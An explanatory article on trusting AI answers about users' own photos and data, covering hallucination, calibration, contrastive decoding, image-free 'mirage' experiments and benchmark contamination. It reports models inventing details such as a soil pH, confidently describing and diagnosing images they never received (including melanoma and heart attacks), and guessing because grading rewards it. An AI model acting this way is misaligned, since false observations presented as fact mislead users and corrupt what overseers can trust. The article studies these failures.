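# How far to trust AI explanations of a user's own photographs and data

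## How an AI answer combines general knowledge with a user's photo or data

A vision-language model is an AI system that takes images and text as input and produces text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models, and people use them to ask about their own material, such as a rash, a bank statement, a page of laboratory results or a sick houseplant. The supplied evidence is the photograph, table, document or record that the user provides. To explain it, the model also draws on background knowledge, which is what it learned in training. Researchers usually call this parametric knowledge because it is stored in the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. A blended answer combines the supplied evidence with background knowledge.

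Most useful answers about a photograph combine what the model detects in the image with what it already knows. Google DeepMind's *FACTS Benchmark Suite* (2025), a set of tests of factual accuracy, includes a question about the genus of a small brown insect photographed on a leaf. The genus isn't written in the picture, so a model has to pick out the wings and antennae and match them with what it learned about insects. It can go wrong at either step. The suite also tests background knowledge separately, using trivia questions without images.

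The model mixes general knowledge with the user's picture early in processing. Most vision-language models cut a picture into small patches, convert each patch into a list of numbers, and pass those lists to a language model together with the words of the question. The language model then produces its reply a fragment at a time, and each fragment depends on the picture, the question and the text so far. Nothing in the finished text marks which words would have been different without the picture, so the reader has to work that out afterwards.

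### The yellowing leaf

The following case is constructed. A user takes a close-up of one yellowing leaf on a garden plant, uploads it and asks what is wrong. The assistant replies:

> The leaf is yellow between veins that are still green. Iron deficiency shows first on young leaves, magnesium deficiency on older ones. This plant lacks iron. The soil has a pH of 7.8.

The first sentence is an observation claim. It describes what the supplied evidence shows, and anyone with the photograph can check it. The sentence about young and older leaves is a knowledge claim. Its truth doesn't depend on what the user uploaded, and readers can check it in a reference book. "This plant lacks iron" is a linking claim, an inference that applies general knowledge to this user's case. The pH figure is an invented specific, a precise detail that neither the evidence nor sound knowledge supports.

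The general botany agrees with advice from university extension services, which bring research to growers and gardeners. Washington State University Extension's *Common Cultural* describes iron deficiency as yellowing between green veins on new growth, and says magnesium deficiency can also cause yellowing between the veins. The age of the leaf distinguishes the two because the nutrients move differently within the plant. Magnesium is mobile, so older leaves usually suffer first, as Nair and Neu (2017) explain for vegetables. Iron does not move from old tissue to young, as Iowa State University notes in its guidance on maize.

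The linking claim follows from the knowledge claim only if the leaf is young, which the answer never establishes. A close-up of one leaf may not show where on the plant it grew. Even if the leaf is young, a shortage of iron isn't the only possible cause. A diagnostic key from University of Arizona Cooperative Extension (2024) lists iron and manganese shortages as possible causes of yellowing between the veins of new leaves, and a PNW Handbooks key for fruit trees adds zinc. Zinc shortage shortens the stem between leaves near the shoot tip, so that small yellow leaves bunch into rosettes, while a leaf short of iron keeps a fine, lace-like network of green veins. A grower needs to look at the shoot as well as the leaf to tell these shortages apart.

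An ordinary photograph of a leaf cannot show the soil's pH, which measures how acid or alkaline it is. WSU Extension tells gardeners to have their soil tested. An invented pH affects the diagnosis. High-pH soils bind iron, according to WSU Extension, while University of Kentucky's *Interveinal Chlorosis* gives a soil pH below 6.0 as one possible cause of magnesium deficiency in tomatoes and peppers. An invented 7.8 therefore makes iron deficiency seem more likely, whereas 5.6 would have suggested magnesium deficiency. A reader who trusts the number will mistake it for independent support for the diagnosis.

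The same division works for data. Suppose a shop owner uploads a sales spreadsheet and asks about a bad month. "January sales fell by 12%" is an observation claim, "many shops sell less after the holidays" is a knowledge claim, and "your drop is seasonal" is a linking claim. If the AI also writes that two regular customers moved away, and nothing in the spreadsheet shows this, that detail is an invented specific.

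### Six ways the answer can fail

The leaf answer could go wrong in at least six ways, and one answer can combine several of them.

1. The model misreads the evidence. The veins in the photograph have yellowed too, and the answer describes them as green. This slip alone can change the diagnosis, since University of Arizona Cooperative Extension associates overall yellowing, worst on the lower leaves, with a shortage of nitrogen.
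2. The model invents a detail, such as the pH of 7.8. A closer look at the photograph could correct the colour of the veins. It could never correct the pH, because the photograph holds nothing on the point.
3. A general fact is false. Had the answer put magnesium deficiency on young leaves first, the error would lie in background knowledge, and a perfect reading of the photograph would not have prevented it.
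4. A true fact meets the wrong case. The leaf comes from the foot of the plant, where magnesium is the likelier shortage, and the answer still concludes that the plant lacks iron. The observation claim and the knowledge claim are both correct here.
5. The evidence never arrived. The upload failed, or only the first sheet of a spreadsheet got through, and the model answered as if it had everything. Researchers call a confident description of an image that the model never received a mirage.
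6. The answer is surer than the evidence allows. "This plant lacks iron" leaves no room for manganese or zinc, or for magnesium if the leaf is old. The plant may indeed lack iron, and the sentence would still have been too confident when the model produced it.

### Why a single verdict hides the fault

Suppose a laboratory analysis confirms that the plant lacks iron. A grader who compares only the two diagnoses will mark the AI's answer correct, even though the AI invented the soil pH. Meanwhile, the user may try to make the soil more acidic. If its true pH is already below 6.0, that would make things worse because, according to the University of Kentucky, acidic soil makes magnesium unavailable to the plant.

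A correct diagnosis can also rest on a false observation. The sample answer might have opened with "the newest leaves at the tip of the shoot are yellow", although the photograph shows one leaf and no shoot tip. The diagnosis of iron deficiency would still be correct, but the reason for it would be made up. The same made-up observation about an old leaf that lacks magnesium could lead to a wrong diagnosis. A score that counts only final answers would record one success and one failure, but a reader of the explanations would find the same error in both.

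Calling an answer "wrong" doesn't identify which part of it is wrong. A user can check a suspected misreading against the photograph and a doubtful general fact against a reference book. Judging a claim that links the two takes someone who knows plants and can examine the one in the photograph. No single answer can show whether a model is too confident in general, since even well-judged claims of "90% sure" should turn out wrong one time in ten.

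*Believing without Seeing* (He, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025) describes a wrong answer with an explanation that reads well. Asked what period of the day a photograph showed, a vision-language model answered noon, but the correct answer was afternoon. Its explanation cited a clock on a building and shadows that supposedly showed the sun at its peak. The detail about the shadows was false, and the explanation never gave the time on the clock, which would have settled the question. Three existing measures of explanation quality, all designed for text without images, still gave the explanation 0.98, 1.00 and 0.88 out of 1.

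He and colleagues propose to check the explanation piece by piece. One model turns it into yes-or-no questions about the image, a model with access to the image answers them, and the score, which they call visual fidelity, is a simple fraction:

visual fidelity = details confirmed ÷ details checked

The noon explanation scored 0.50. This fraction doesn't reflect what an explanation leaves out, such as the time on the clock, so the paper adds a second score, contrastiveness. This is the explanation's support for the chosen answer divided by its total support for all the candidate answers. The noon explanation supported noon at 0.98, afternoon at 0.72 and morning at 0.01, so its contrastiveness was 0.98 ÷ 1.71, or 0.57. The leaf answer would probably score low on contrastiveness, because yellow tissue between green veins fits a deficiency of iron, manganese, zinc or magnesium.

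Their results suggest that true observations and right answers are only weakly linked. Across three models and three sets of 500 questions, visual fidelity averaged 0.106 higher for right answers than for wrong ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. The measure may account for some of this weakness, since the checking model, GPT-4o, can also misread pictures. The tested models were LLaVA-1.5, Qwen2.5-VL and a May 2024 version of GPT-4o, all well behind those in use in late 2026. The size of the gap today is therefore unknown, but observations and answers need separate checks whatever its size.

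### Grounding, hallucination, faithfulness and calibration

Four words recur in research on these failures, and some of them carry more than one meaning.

Grounding is the dependence of an answer on the supplied evidence. One way to test it is to swap the photograph. Suppose a model says that a yellowing leaf has green veins, a typical sign of iron deficiency. If it says the same about a photograph of an evenly yellow leaf, the statement did not depend on the picture. It may have come from the language prior, the answer that the model would favour from the wording of the question alone. The words "yellowing leaf" may be enough to bring up iron deficiency. This test does not show whether a statement is true. A model can use the picture and still be wrong, as when it mistakes a real shadow on the leaf for a brown spot, or it can be right by luck without using the picture.

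Hallucination is the broad term for output that presents as fact something that the evidence, or the world, does not support. It covers the misread veins, the made-up pH and the false rule about magnesium. The term is convenient, but the narrower names above are more useful for identifying what went wrong.

An explanation is faithful if it describes what actually produced the answer, and unfaithful if it only sounds plausible. Suppose the leaf answer cites the green veins, but the model would have answered "iron" for any picture of a yellow leaf. The observation about the veins is then true, but the explanation is unfaithful. He and colleagues explain that a model can generate its reasoning first and condition the answer on it, or give the answer first and justify it afterwards. Only reasoning that comes before the answer can have contributed to it, and even then the answer may depend on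 something the reasoning leaves out. He and colleagues use "faithful" in a different sense, to describe an explanation that is true to the image.

A model is calibrated when its stated confidence matches the share of its answers that are correct. If a calibrated model gives a hundred answers at 90% confidence, about ninety are right. Few everyday answers include a percentage, but "clearly", "probably" and an unqualified statement such as "this plant lacks iron" all convey a degree of confidence. When the evidence cannot support any answer with reasonable confidence, the model can abstain by declining to answer or asking for better evidence.

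### What developers say they want

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents that describe how their models should behave, and both address confidence and honesty. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, of 29 October 2026, announced the current edition of its Model Spec, reorganised around five values. One is honesty and transparency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. (Another is "faithfulness to human intent", a third sense of "faithfulness", unrelated to whether an explanation names the true cause of an answer.) In August, OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) had recorded a new section on being clear about capabilities and limits. The August edition also clarified how to handle false or unsupported premises, as when a user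 asks for the best cure for iron deficiency but the photograph shows no sign of it. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz compared the October text with its predecessor and judged the two similar in philosophy and in practice.

*Claude's Constitution* (Anthropic, 2026) says that Anthropic's model, Claude, should acknowledge uncertainty or lack of knowledge where relevant, and convey neither more nor less confidence than it has. Claude should not create false impressions through selective emphasis or statements that are only technically true. Its visible reasoning should also reflect the reasoning that actually drives its behaviour, which is faithfulness in the sense above. The document counts deliberately vague answers, given to avoid controversy or placate people, as a breach of honesty, and says that needless caveats make a response worse.

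A confident description of a photograph that never arrived would break both companies' standards, since it misstates what the model had to go on. The sample answer about the leaf would fall short as well. A version closer to what they ask for, again constructed, might run:

> The leaf is yellow between green veins. I can't tell from this close-up whether it is young or old. The pattern suggests too little iron or manganese if the leaf is young, but too little magnesium is more likely if it is older. A photo of the whole plant would narrow down the cause, and a soil test would give you the pH.

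This answer withholds a diagnosis but is still specific, because it states the observation, the general rule, the missing fact and how to get it.

Both documents set out aims, and how far actual models meet them has to be measured. In March, Guo and Wolfe (2026) introduced OpenAI's own suite of tests for whether its models follow the Model Spec, which they call a "north star". According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, OpenAI acknowledged in October that its current models do not yet fully reflect the new edition.

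## Theories of why models say more than the evidence shows

A model that says "This plant lacks iron" can claim more than the photograph shows for different reasons. The photograph may have had too little influence on the answer, or it may have fit several diagnoses and the model stated one as fact. Researchers try to explain the first problem by studying how vision-language models process images internally, and the second mainly by studying how developers train and grade models.

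### From picture to reply

Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, describe the usual three-part design of these models. A vision encoder turns the picture into lists of numbers. A projection module converts those into image tokens, which have the same form as the language model's text tokens (words or pieces of words). The language model, which was trained on text, then writes the reply.

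The model receives the image only at the start, but its own words continue to affect the rest of the reply. If the first sentence wrongly calls the veins green, the next sentence can build on the mistake.

### How much a photograph should change the answer

At each step the language model gives every possible next token a probability. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose that "iron" and "magnesium" are the only possible diagnoses. Write p(answer | image, question) for the probability of an answer given both the picture and the question, and p(answer | question) for its probability given the question alone. The second quantity puts a number on the language prior. The image's contribution to an answer is the logarithm of their ratio:

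image's contribution = log [ p(answer | image, question) ÷ p(answer | question) ]

The contribution is positive if the picture made the answer more likely, negative if it made the answer less likely, and zero if it made no difference.

Suppose the words "yellowing leaf" alone justify a probability of 0.6 for iron deficiency and 0.4 for magnesium deficiency. The user then uploads a photograph so blurred that it would look the same in either case. The likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the picture is under each diagnosis, is 1, so the probability of iron deficiency stays at 0.6.

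The user then sends a clear photograph in which the older leaves are the yellow ones. Suppose this picture is nine times as likely if the plant lacks magnesium as if it lacks iron. Multiplying each prior by its relative likelihood gives 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for iron and 0.4 × 9 = 3.6 for magnesium. Dividing each by their sum, 4.2, makes the probabilities add up to 1, so iron falls to about 0.14 and magnesium rises to about 0.86. The image changes the natural logarithm of iron's probability by about −1.4 and that of magnesium's by about +0.8.

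A model that ignores the photograph puts iron at 0.6 for both pictures. That figure is right for the blurred picture, so a test using only blurred pictures would not reveal the fault.

The contribution measures grounding rather than truth, so a model that mistook the old leaves for young ones would show a large contribution in the wrong direction. The reader sees none of these probabilities. A system that always writes the most probable token, a method called greedy decoding, will write "iron" whether its probability is 0.6 or 0.99.

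### Where the image's information goes

A model could fail to use the clear photograph because the encoder missed the old leaves, the projection module garbled the information about them, or the language model received that information but did not use it. Studies of the internals of open models are relevant to all three possibilities.

*Reading Images Like Texts* (2025) reports that in the open model LLaVA-1.5, the encoder's earlier layers recognise attributes and its later layers work out which kind of object is present. *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes experiments on charts in which researchers altered the models' internal numbers at chosen positions and checked the effect on the answer. In the earliest layer, interventions at the plotted data points succeeded every time, across all tasks and models. In deeper layers,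 the information had spread to other parts of the image, so no small set of tokens held all of it.

The handover to the language model seems to work better than one might expect from two systems trained separately. *LatentLens* (2026) found that researchers can interpret image tokens as language at every layer of the language model, including the first. When they enter, the tokens already resemble the model's mid-layer representations of words in context.

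Information then has to travel from the image tokens to the place where the reply begins. It travels through attention, the operation by which a model updates one token using a weighted mix of others. *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) found that the last few tokens before the reply receive the meaning of the question first and then the image information, which is carried by a small number of attention units in the middle and later layers. This shows that a model could process the picture well and still fail to transfer the information, though the order does not show that the question outweighs the picture.

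Bendre and colleagues found a case in which a model retained the relevant information but still answered wrongly. They tested LLaVA-1.5 with 9,000 yes-or-no questions about objects in photographs, and half of the questions named an absent object. At each layer they trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from the model's internal numbers whether the object is present. The probe could do so from layer 8 onwards, yet the mistaken "Yes" had formed by layer 12. The encoder was therefore not at fault in many of these errors.

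A successful probe shows that a classifier can find the information in the model, but the model may not use it. An intervention that changes the answer shows that the altered numbers mattered. Neither explains why a model fails to use information it has. Bendre and colleagues report the common explanation that models rely on their language prior when visual evidence is weak and favour objects that often appear together in training data, such as a fork beside a plate. The researchers who named the mirage suspect that models learn shortcuts that bypass the image. Both explanations are plausible but remain conjectures. A direct test would strengthen the image's influence on the answer and check whether the false statements disappeared.

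### Contrastive decoding

Contrastive decoding was an attempt to do just that, without retraining the model. The idea began with text. As Bendre and colleagues recount, its inventors ran a weak "amateur" model beside the main one and suppressed the words that only the amateur preferred. Leng and colleagues carried it over to images in 2023. In their version the amateur is the same vision-language model looking at a picture spoiled with noise, which stands in for the prediction without an image. The method subtracts the amateur's scores:

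adjusted score = (1 + α) × score with the image − α × score with the spoiled image

The scores are log probabilities plus a constant that is the same for every token. The parameter α sets the strength of the correction and is usually 1. At that setting, the formula adds the image's contribution, as defined above, to the ordinary score, which already includes it once.

Even in theory, this correction helps only models that use the picture somewhat but too little. In the leaf example, suppose the spoiled picture returns the pure language prior of 0.6 for iron, and the right figure given the clear photograph is 0.14. If a model underuses the photograph and puts iron at 0.4, the correction lowers this to about 0.23, which is closer to the right figure. If a model already has the right figure, the correction lowers it to about 0.02 and makes the model far too sure of magnesium, because the formula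 counts the same evidence twice. If a model ignores the photograph, the clear and spoiled pictures give identical scores and the correction does nothing.

Most of the promising early results for visual contrastive decoding came from POPE, a test made of questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?", half of which have the answer "Yes". *The Mirage of Performance Gains* (Yin, Si and Wang, 2025) examined where the gains came from. On one set of photographs, LLaVA-1.5 said "Yes" too rarely, 39.2% of the time. The method raised that to 46.4%, and accuracy rose from 87.1% to 88.6%. On another set, where the model already said "Yes" too often, the method again produced more "Yes" answers, and accuracy fell from 80.9% to 78.0%.

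When shown a distorted picture, the model mostly answered "No", and subtracting that answer pushes the result towards "Yes" whatever the photograph contains. Yin and colleagues got similar gains on POPE by adding the instruction "Answer Yes if possible" to the question.

They traced another part of the gains to a safeguard. Contrastive decoding usually discards any token whose probability, given the real image, is less than a set fraction of the top token's, often a tenth. In one of their examples, the model gave "No" 91.2% and "Yes" 8.8% when asked about a mobile phone that was not in the picture. A system that picks its answer at random according to these probabilities would be wrong about one time in eleven. The safeguard removes "Yes", because 8.8 is less than a tenth of 91.2, so the system would always answer correctly even without the subtraction.

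Bendre and colleagues extended the criticism to the model's internals and to free-form descriptions. When LLaVA-1.5 wrongly answered "Yes", visual contrastive decoding pushed the answer further towards "Yes" in 96.5% of cases. Adding the same number to the "Yes" score for every question, whatever the picture, was more accurate than any of the three contrastive methods they tested, although they chose the number that worked best on the test itself.

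For free descriptions they counted the captions that mentioned an absent object:

| Model | Random sampling | Visual contrastive decoding | Greedy decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 57.4% | 57.2% | 50.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 31.2% | 28.8% | 22.8% |
| InternVL3 | 33.5% | 33.5% | 29.4% |

Always choosing the most probable word did better than the contrastive method on every model. On LLaVA-1.5, replacing the subtraction with random noise also did better, at 51.4%.

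This is strong evidence against the method as usually applied, but it has some limits. The work on internals covers one model and one test, the caption count covers only eighty kinds of object, and all three models are small and open. Researchers also continue to design variants, and Bendre and colleagues did not test the one proposed in *Mask What Matters* (2026), which aligns the spoiled part of the picture with the objects in it.

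According to Bendre and colleagues, the spoiled run still carried much of the information about which objects were present, so the subtraction cancelled part of the signal it was meant to bring out. Because the method never isolated the language prior, its failure cannot show that the prior is harmless. Images that contradict expectations test the prior's effect more directly.

### Why a guess comes out as a statement

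Even a perfect reading of the blurred photograph gives only a 0.6 chance of iron. An honest reply would be "possibly iron" or a request for a better picture. *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech (2025), offers a theory of why models so often give a definite answer instead. The paper begins with a small demonstration in which an open model was asked for Kalai's birthday and told to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates.

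Part of the theory concerns pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text from a huge collection of it. Anyone can turn such a model into a judge of statements by accepting those to which it gives more than a certain probability. Kalai and colleagues prove a link between the two roles, which holds approximately for a model whose probabilities are well calibrated:

share of generated statements that are false ≥ about 2 × share of statements that the judge misclassifies

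The judge does well on spelling, which follows patterns, but badly on birthdays, unless the training text repeats them often. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, the theory predicts that the model will get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong at this stage, even if the training text contains no errors. The proof also covers inputs that include images. The pH of a user's soil is like a stranger's birthday in that no general pattern determines it, so a model can only produce a plausible number.

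Kalai and colleagues argue that such errors persist after later training, which is meant to remove them, because tests reward guessing. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can raise a score but never lower it. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined used this grading. Developers choose between models by their scores, which favors models that guess.

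Their remedy is to charge for errors and to state the charge in the question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1−t) points, where t is the confidence below which the model should abstain. For a model that is right with probability p, the expected score from answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. With t = 0.75 the penalty is 0.75 ÷ 0.25 = 3. Four answers at exactly 75% confidence would earn three points and lose three. (The preprint prints a penalty of 2 for this threshold, but its own formula gives 3, as does the later journal version.)

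Applied to the leaf, the two ways of grading recommend different behaviour:

| Photograph | Best diagnosis | Expected score, right-or-wrong | Expected score, penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred | Iron, 0.60 | 0.60, so answer | −0.60, so abstain |
| Clear | Magnesium, 0.86 | 0.86, so answer | 0.43, so answer |

Right-or-wrong grading rewards a model for giving a diagnosis from either picture, but with a penalty for wrong answers, the model does better to give one only from the clear picture. This argument explains the invented pH less well, because nobody asked for a pH and a grade for the diagnosis alone gives no credit for it.

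The journal version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), adds an experiment with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered factual questions twice, compared its two answers, and abstained if they disagreed. This reduced errors but also accuracy (from 0.49 to 0.42 for GPT-5), so a developer who measured only accuracy would have rejected the change. When questions came with a stated penalty of 1 point for errors, the same check raised GPT-5's average score from 0.18 to 0.30. The experiment shows how a scoring rule can make a useful safeguard look harmful, but it does not show that scoring rules caused the models to guess.

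### Objections to the incentive theory

*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) also points out that Kalai and colleagues name both missing knowledge and the reward for answering as causes, but do not separate the two empirically. A model may invent a soil pH because training rewarded guessing, or simply because it predicts plausible text.

The incentive to guess also depends on the type of question. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) notes that on a multiple-choice test even a blind guess may be right, so guessing always beats abstaining. In free text a blind guess is almost certain to be wrong, so the incentive exists only if the model has some clue. People who ask about a photograph nearly always want a free-text answer. The model still has an incentive to guess about the leaf, because 0.6 for iron is a good clue.

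Others dispute how far better grading could reduce hallucination. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that theoretical limits and flawed data guarantee some hallucination, and that grading merely amplifies it. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* argues that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain. It gives the example of a program that answers a fixed list of questions from a database and otherwise says "I don't know". Such a program would never hallucinate, but it would be of little use to someone with a sick houseplant. The two positions are closer than they sound, since the dispute is over how many useful answers a model must give up to avoid false ones.

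The findings that most challenge the remedy come from experiments in which models are told the penalty for errors. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) tested 11 frontier models this way, with penalties as high as 100 points for an error against 1 point for a right answer. With the highest penalty, answering makes sense only above 99% confidence, yet the models rarely abstained. A strong model might be that reliable on school arithmetic, one of the three subjects, but this is less likely on the graduate-level science questions. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026), average scores on hard questions turned negative as penalties rose, and also instructing models to use their stated confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

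The four models Kalai and colleagues tested responded somewhat better, abstaining more as the stated threshold rose. But without the consistency check, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9 points, so each would have done better by never answering. The wording of the instruction may matter more than the penalty. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) reviews studies in which a plain instruction to abstain had more effect than the size of the penalty, and one in which an explicit "I don't know" instruction caused a small Llama model to stop answering most questions.

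The theory is about what training rewarded, so these results do not refute it. A model can keep a habit of guessing even where guessing loses points. But the results make it less likely that a user could cure a model's overconfidence by describing the consequences of a mistake.

Models have a level of confidence that they could use to make better decisions about when to answer. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) measured the confidence of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, and then gave it the option to abstain. Low confidence predicted abstention, but the model tended to abstain only when its confidence was below about 39%. A model with that threshold would name iron from the blurred photograph instead of abstaining.

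Training can change such habits. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) rewarded models for saying "I don't know". Moderate rewards significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. Teaching a model to adjust to the stakes seems harder. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* cites a study in which models remained insensitive to the threshold for answering even after training with it written into the question.

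The training experiments show that rewards can change how often a model abstains. It is still a conjecture that right-or-wrong benchmarks made today's commercial assistants sound confident, and there are rival explanations. The academic Wei Xing offers a commercial one in an essay on ScienceAlert. He argues that users want a confident answer to any question, and that working out whether a model is sure enough to give one takes extra computation. If he is right, new scoring rules would leave much of the pressure for confident answers in place.

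## Experiments in which the image is missing

A researcher can test whether a photograph affected an answer by removing it and asking the same question again. If the answer stays the same, the model did not need the photograph to produce it. The reply without the photograph estimates p(answer | question), the language prior in the formula for the image's contribution. The researcher can then compare this reply with the reply to the full request.

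When the image is missing, open questions show how often a model describes a picture it never received. Multiple-choice questions, where the model has to pick an option, show how many answers it can get right from the wording alone. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) tested commercial models from 2025 with both kinds of question.

### Descriptions of pictures that do not exist

Phantom-0 is their set of 200 open questions in 20 categories, ranging from chest X-rays and skin lesions to bird species, circuit diagrams and handwritten notes. Every question presupposes a picture, as in "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?" The researchers sent each one as text alone, with no further instructions. GPT-5 then sorted the replies:

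mirage rate = 100% − share of replies that mention a missing image or express uncertainty

The models included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. All of them gave confident descriptions more than 60% of the time on average.

The replies were full of invented details. When asked for a plant's common name, Gemini 3 Pro answered fiddle-leaf fig and described its leathery, violin-shaped leaves. It also gave a Texas licence plate number and counted exactly ninety-eight people in a crowd. When asked which tissue a microscope slide showed, GPT-5 answered kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered heart muscle, and each listed textbook features of the tissue it named. The knowledge claims in such a reply can be correct even though every observation claim is made up.

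A mirage can also be reassuring. GPT-5 wrote a radiology report on a missing chest X-ray, in the standard format, and concluded that it showed no acute abnormality. That would be true for many patients. This is one reason Asadi and colleagues distinguish mirages from hallucinations, which they define as false details added to a real task. In a mirage, the model falsely assumes there is a picture, but its conclusion may still be right.

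The mirage rate depends on how GPT-5 sorted the replies. GPT-5 checked whether each reply hedged or admitted that the image was missing, but not whether it described anything. A flat refusal that never mentioned the image would count as a mirage, while an invented description containing the word "probably" might not. The rate is therefore a fair measure of how often a model answers without any warning, but a rougher measure of how often it invents an image description.

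The rate rose for all but one of the models when the researchers added an instruction to base statements on the visual evidence, and most models reached 90–100%. Instructions of this kind are common in tests of vision-language models. This one probably raised the rate because it implies that there is visual evidence.

The experiment used developer interfaces, but most people use these models in a chat app. Asadi and colleagues noticed that the apps acknowledged a missing image more often, and they infer that the companies have added safeguards. But adding a line that said the message had one attachment brought the mirages back at similar rates. A failed upload could create the same situation if the model receives a note from the app that a file is attached but the file itself never arrives.

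### Diagnoses from missing scans

In another experiment, the researchers examined what the invented pictures contain. They asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe "my" skin mole, ECG (a recording of the heart's electrical activity), brain MRI, chest X-ray or pathology image and to give a final diagnosis. They wrote in the prompt that one image was attached, but attached none. They repeated each request 200 times, changing only the random seed, a number that controls the randomness in the model's choice of words.

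"Normal" was among the most common results. So was the category for no diagnosis, which combined admissions that the image was missing, refusals and empty replies. But diseases together clearly outnumbered normal findings, and some of the most frequent were melanoma, carcinoma and a type of heart attack that needs emergency treatment. Someone whose photograph of a harmless mole failed to upload could therefore receive a diagnosis of skin cancer.

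Each batch of 200 replies is in effect a sample from the language prior. Asadi and colleagues see a systematic bias towards alarming interpretations in these replies. The bias may simply arise because doctors usually take a tissue sample when they already suspect disease, so a model that reproduced the mix of cases in medical writing would often name diseases. The prompt also explicitly asked for a diagnosis. These explanations don't make the replies less dangerous, but they make it hard to say how far the bias would extend to differently worded questions or to models other than Gemini 3 Pro.

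### High scores without pictures

Developers usually demonstrate a model's visual ability with benchmarks, standard sets of questions about images. To see how much these scores owe to the images, Asadi and colleagues defined the mirage score:

mirage score = accuracy without images ÷ accuracy with images

Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 kept 70–80% of their accuracy on average when the images were removed from six benchmarks, three of them medical. The average share kept on each benchmark ranged from 60% to 99%, with the medical benchmarks towards the top.

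On MicroVQA, a benchmark of 1,042 multiple-choice questions about microscope images, GPT-5.1 answered 456 questions (43.8%) correctly without the images in one set of runs. With the images, it scored 61.5%. Its mirage score is therefore 43.8 ÷ 61.5, or 71%.

Some of that is luck. The questions have five options, so random guessing would get about 20% right and earn a mirage score of 33% (20 ÷ 61.5). Subtracting 20 points from the accuracies with and without the images gives a score of 57% (23.8 ÷ 41.5). Luck matters more on VQA-RAD, a radiology benchmark of 430 yes-or-no questions. A model that scored 75% there with the images would have a mirage score of 67% even if it guessed at random without them. The researchers attribute the high medical scores to the statistical character of medicine, where knowing which conditions are common helps a lot. Yes-or-no questions probably contribute too.

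The benchmark prompts also differed from the bare questions of Phantom-0. They told the model that it was an expert, named the benchmark and, on most of the tests, demanded exactly one answer, so a reply that pointed out the missing image would have been marked wrong. A high mirage score therefore measures what a model can get from the text when it has to answer, and is weak evidence of how readily it would make up a picture for a user. Naming the benchmark also raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy without images on two medical benchmarks, which suggests that the model had learned patterns from these public tests, or some of the questions themselves, during training.

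Asadi and colleagues write that in every pairing of model and benchmark, the accuracy without images was larger than the amount the images added. Counts elsewhere in their paper don't fully agree. Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 335 of the MicroVQA questions (32.1%) without images and 68.8% with them, so the images added 36.7 points. Those figures give it a mirage score of 47%. The two parts of the paper may rest on different runs or prompts, but the discrepancy is a reason to treat the 70–80% as approximate.

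### A model that could not see

The researchers also trained a text-only model, Qwen 2.5 with 3 billion parameters, which is small and open. They used 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a very large chest X-ray benchmark, with the X-rays removed. On questions held back from training, the model outperformed every frontier model in the comparison and beat the radiologists' average by more than 10%. The base model was released about nine months before the benchmark, so its original training data is unlikely to have included the test questions.

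The comparison with doctors was unfair because the small model had been trained on 100,000 questions from the same source and had learned which answers tend to go with which wording. It would be useless on a real patient's X-ray, which doesn't come with four options written by a test designer. The experiment shows that a score on this benchmark, even one above that of radiologists, doesn't prove that a system can read an X-ray.

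The explanations are the more troubling part for anyone who relies on them. Some of the text-only model's reasons for its answers were indistinguishable from the benchmark's own reference explanations, so a reader who saw only the text could not have known that the model had no X-ray.

### Telling the model to guess

People who build benchmarks already try to remove questions that a model can answer without the image. They often tell a model that there is no image, ask for its best guess, and drop the questions it gets right. Asadi and colleagues tested whether this method catches all such questions. They ran GPT-5.1 on three of the benchmarks without images, first without mentioning that the images were missing. They then repeated the test with an added sentence telling the model that the image was missing and asking for its best guess.

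Accuracy fell on all three benchmarks when the prompt stated that the image was missing. On MMMU-Pro, which covers 30 academic subjects, GPT-5.1 did better in 23 subjects when the prompt didn't mention the missing image, worse in 5 and equally well in 2. Both prompts contained the same questions, so a filter that relies on guesses from a model told that the image is missing will leave in questions that the model can answer without it.

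The researchers' tentative explanation is that a model told to guess reasons cautiously from the question, whereas a model that proceeds as if the picture were there also draws on hidden patterns in the test. They describe this as an inference that still needs a study of the model's internals. The added sentence also asked the model to give a reason for its answer, so the two prompts differed in more than one respect. The comparison included only one model, GPT-5.1.

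### B-Clean

The researchers propose B-Clean as a remedy for contaminated benchmarks. Every model in the comparison first takes the test without images, under the silent prompt. B-Clean then removes any question that at least one model answered correctly, and the models answer the remaining questions with the images included.

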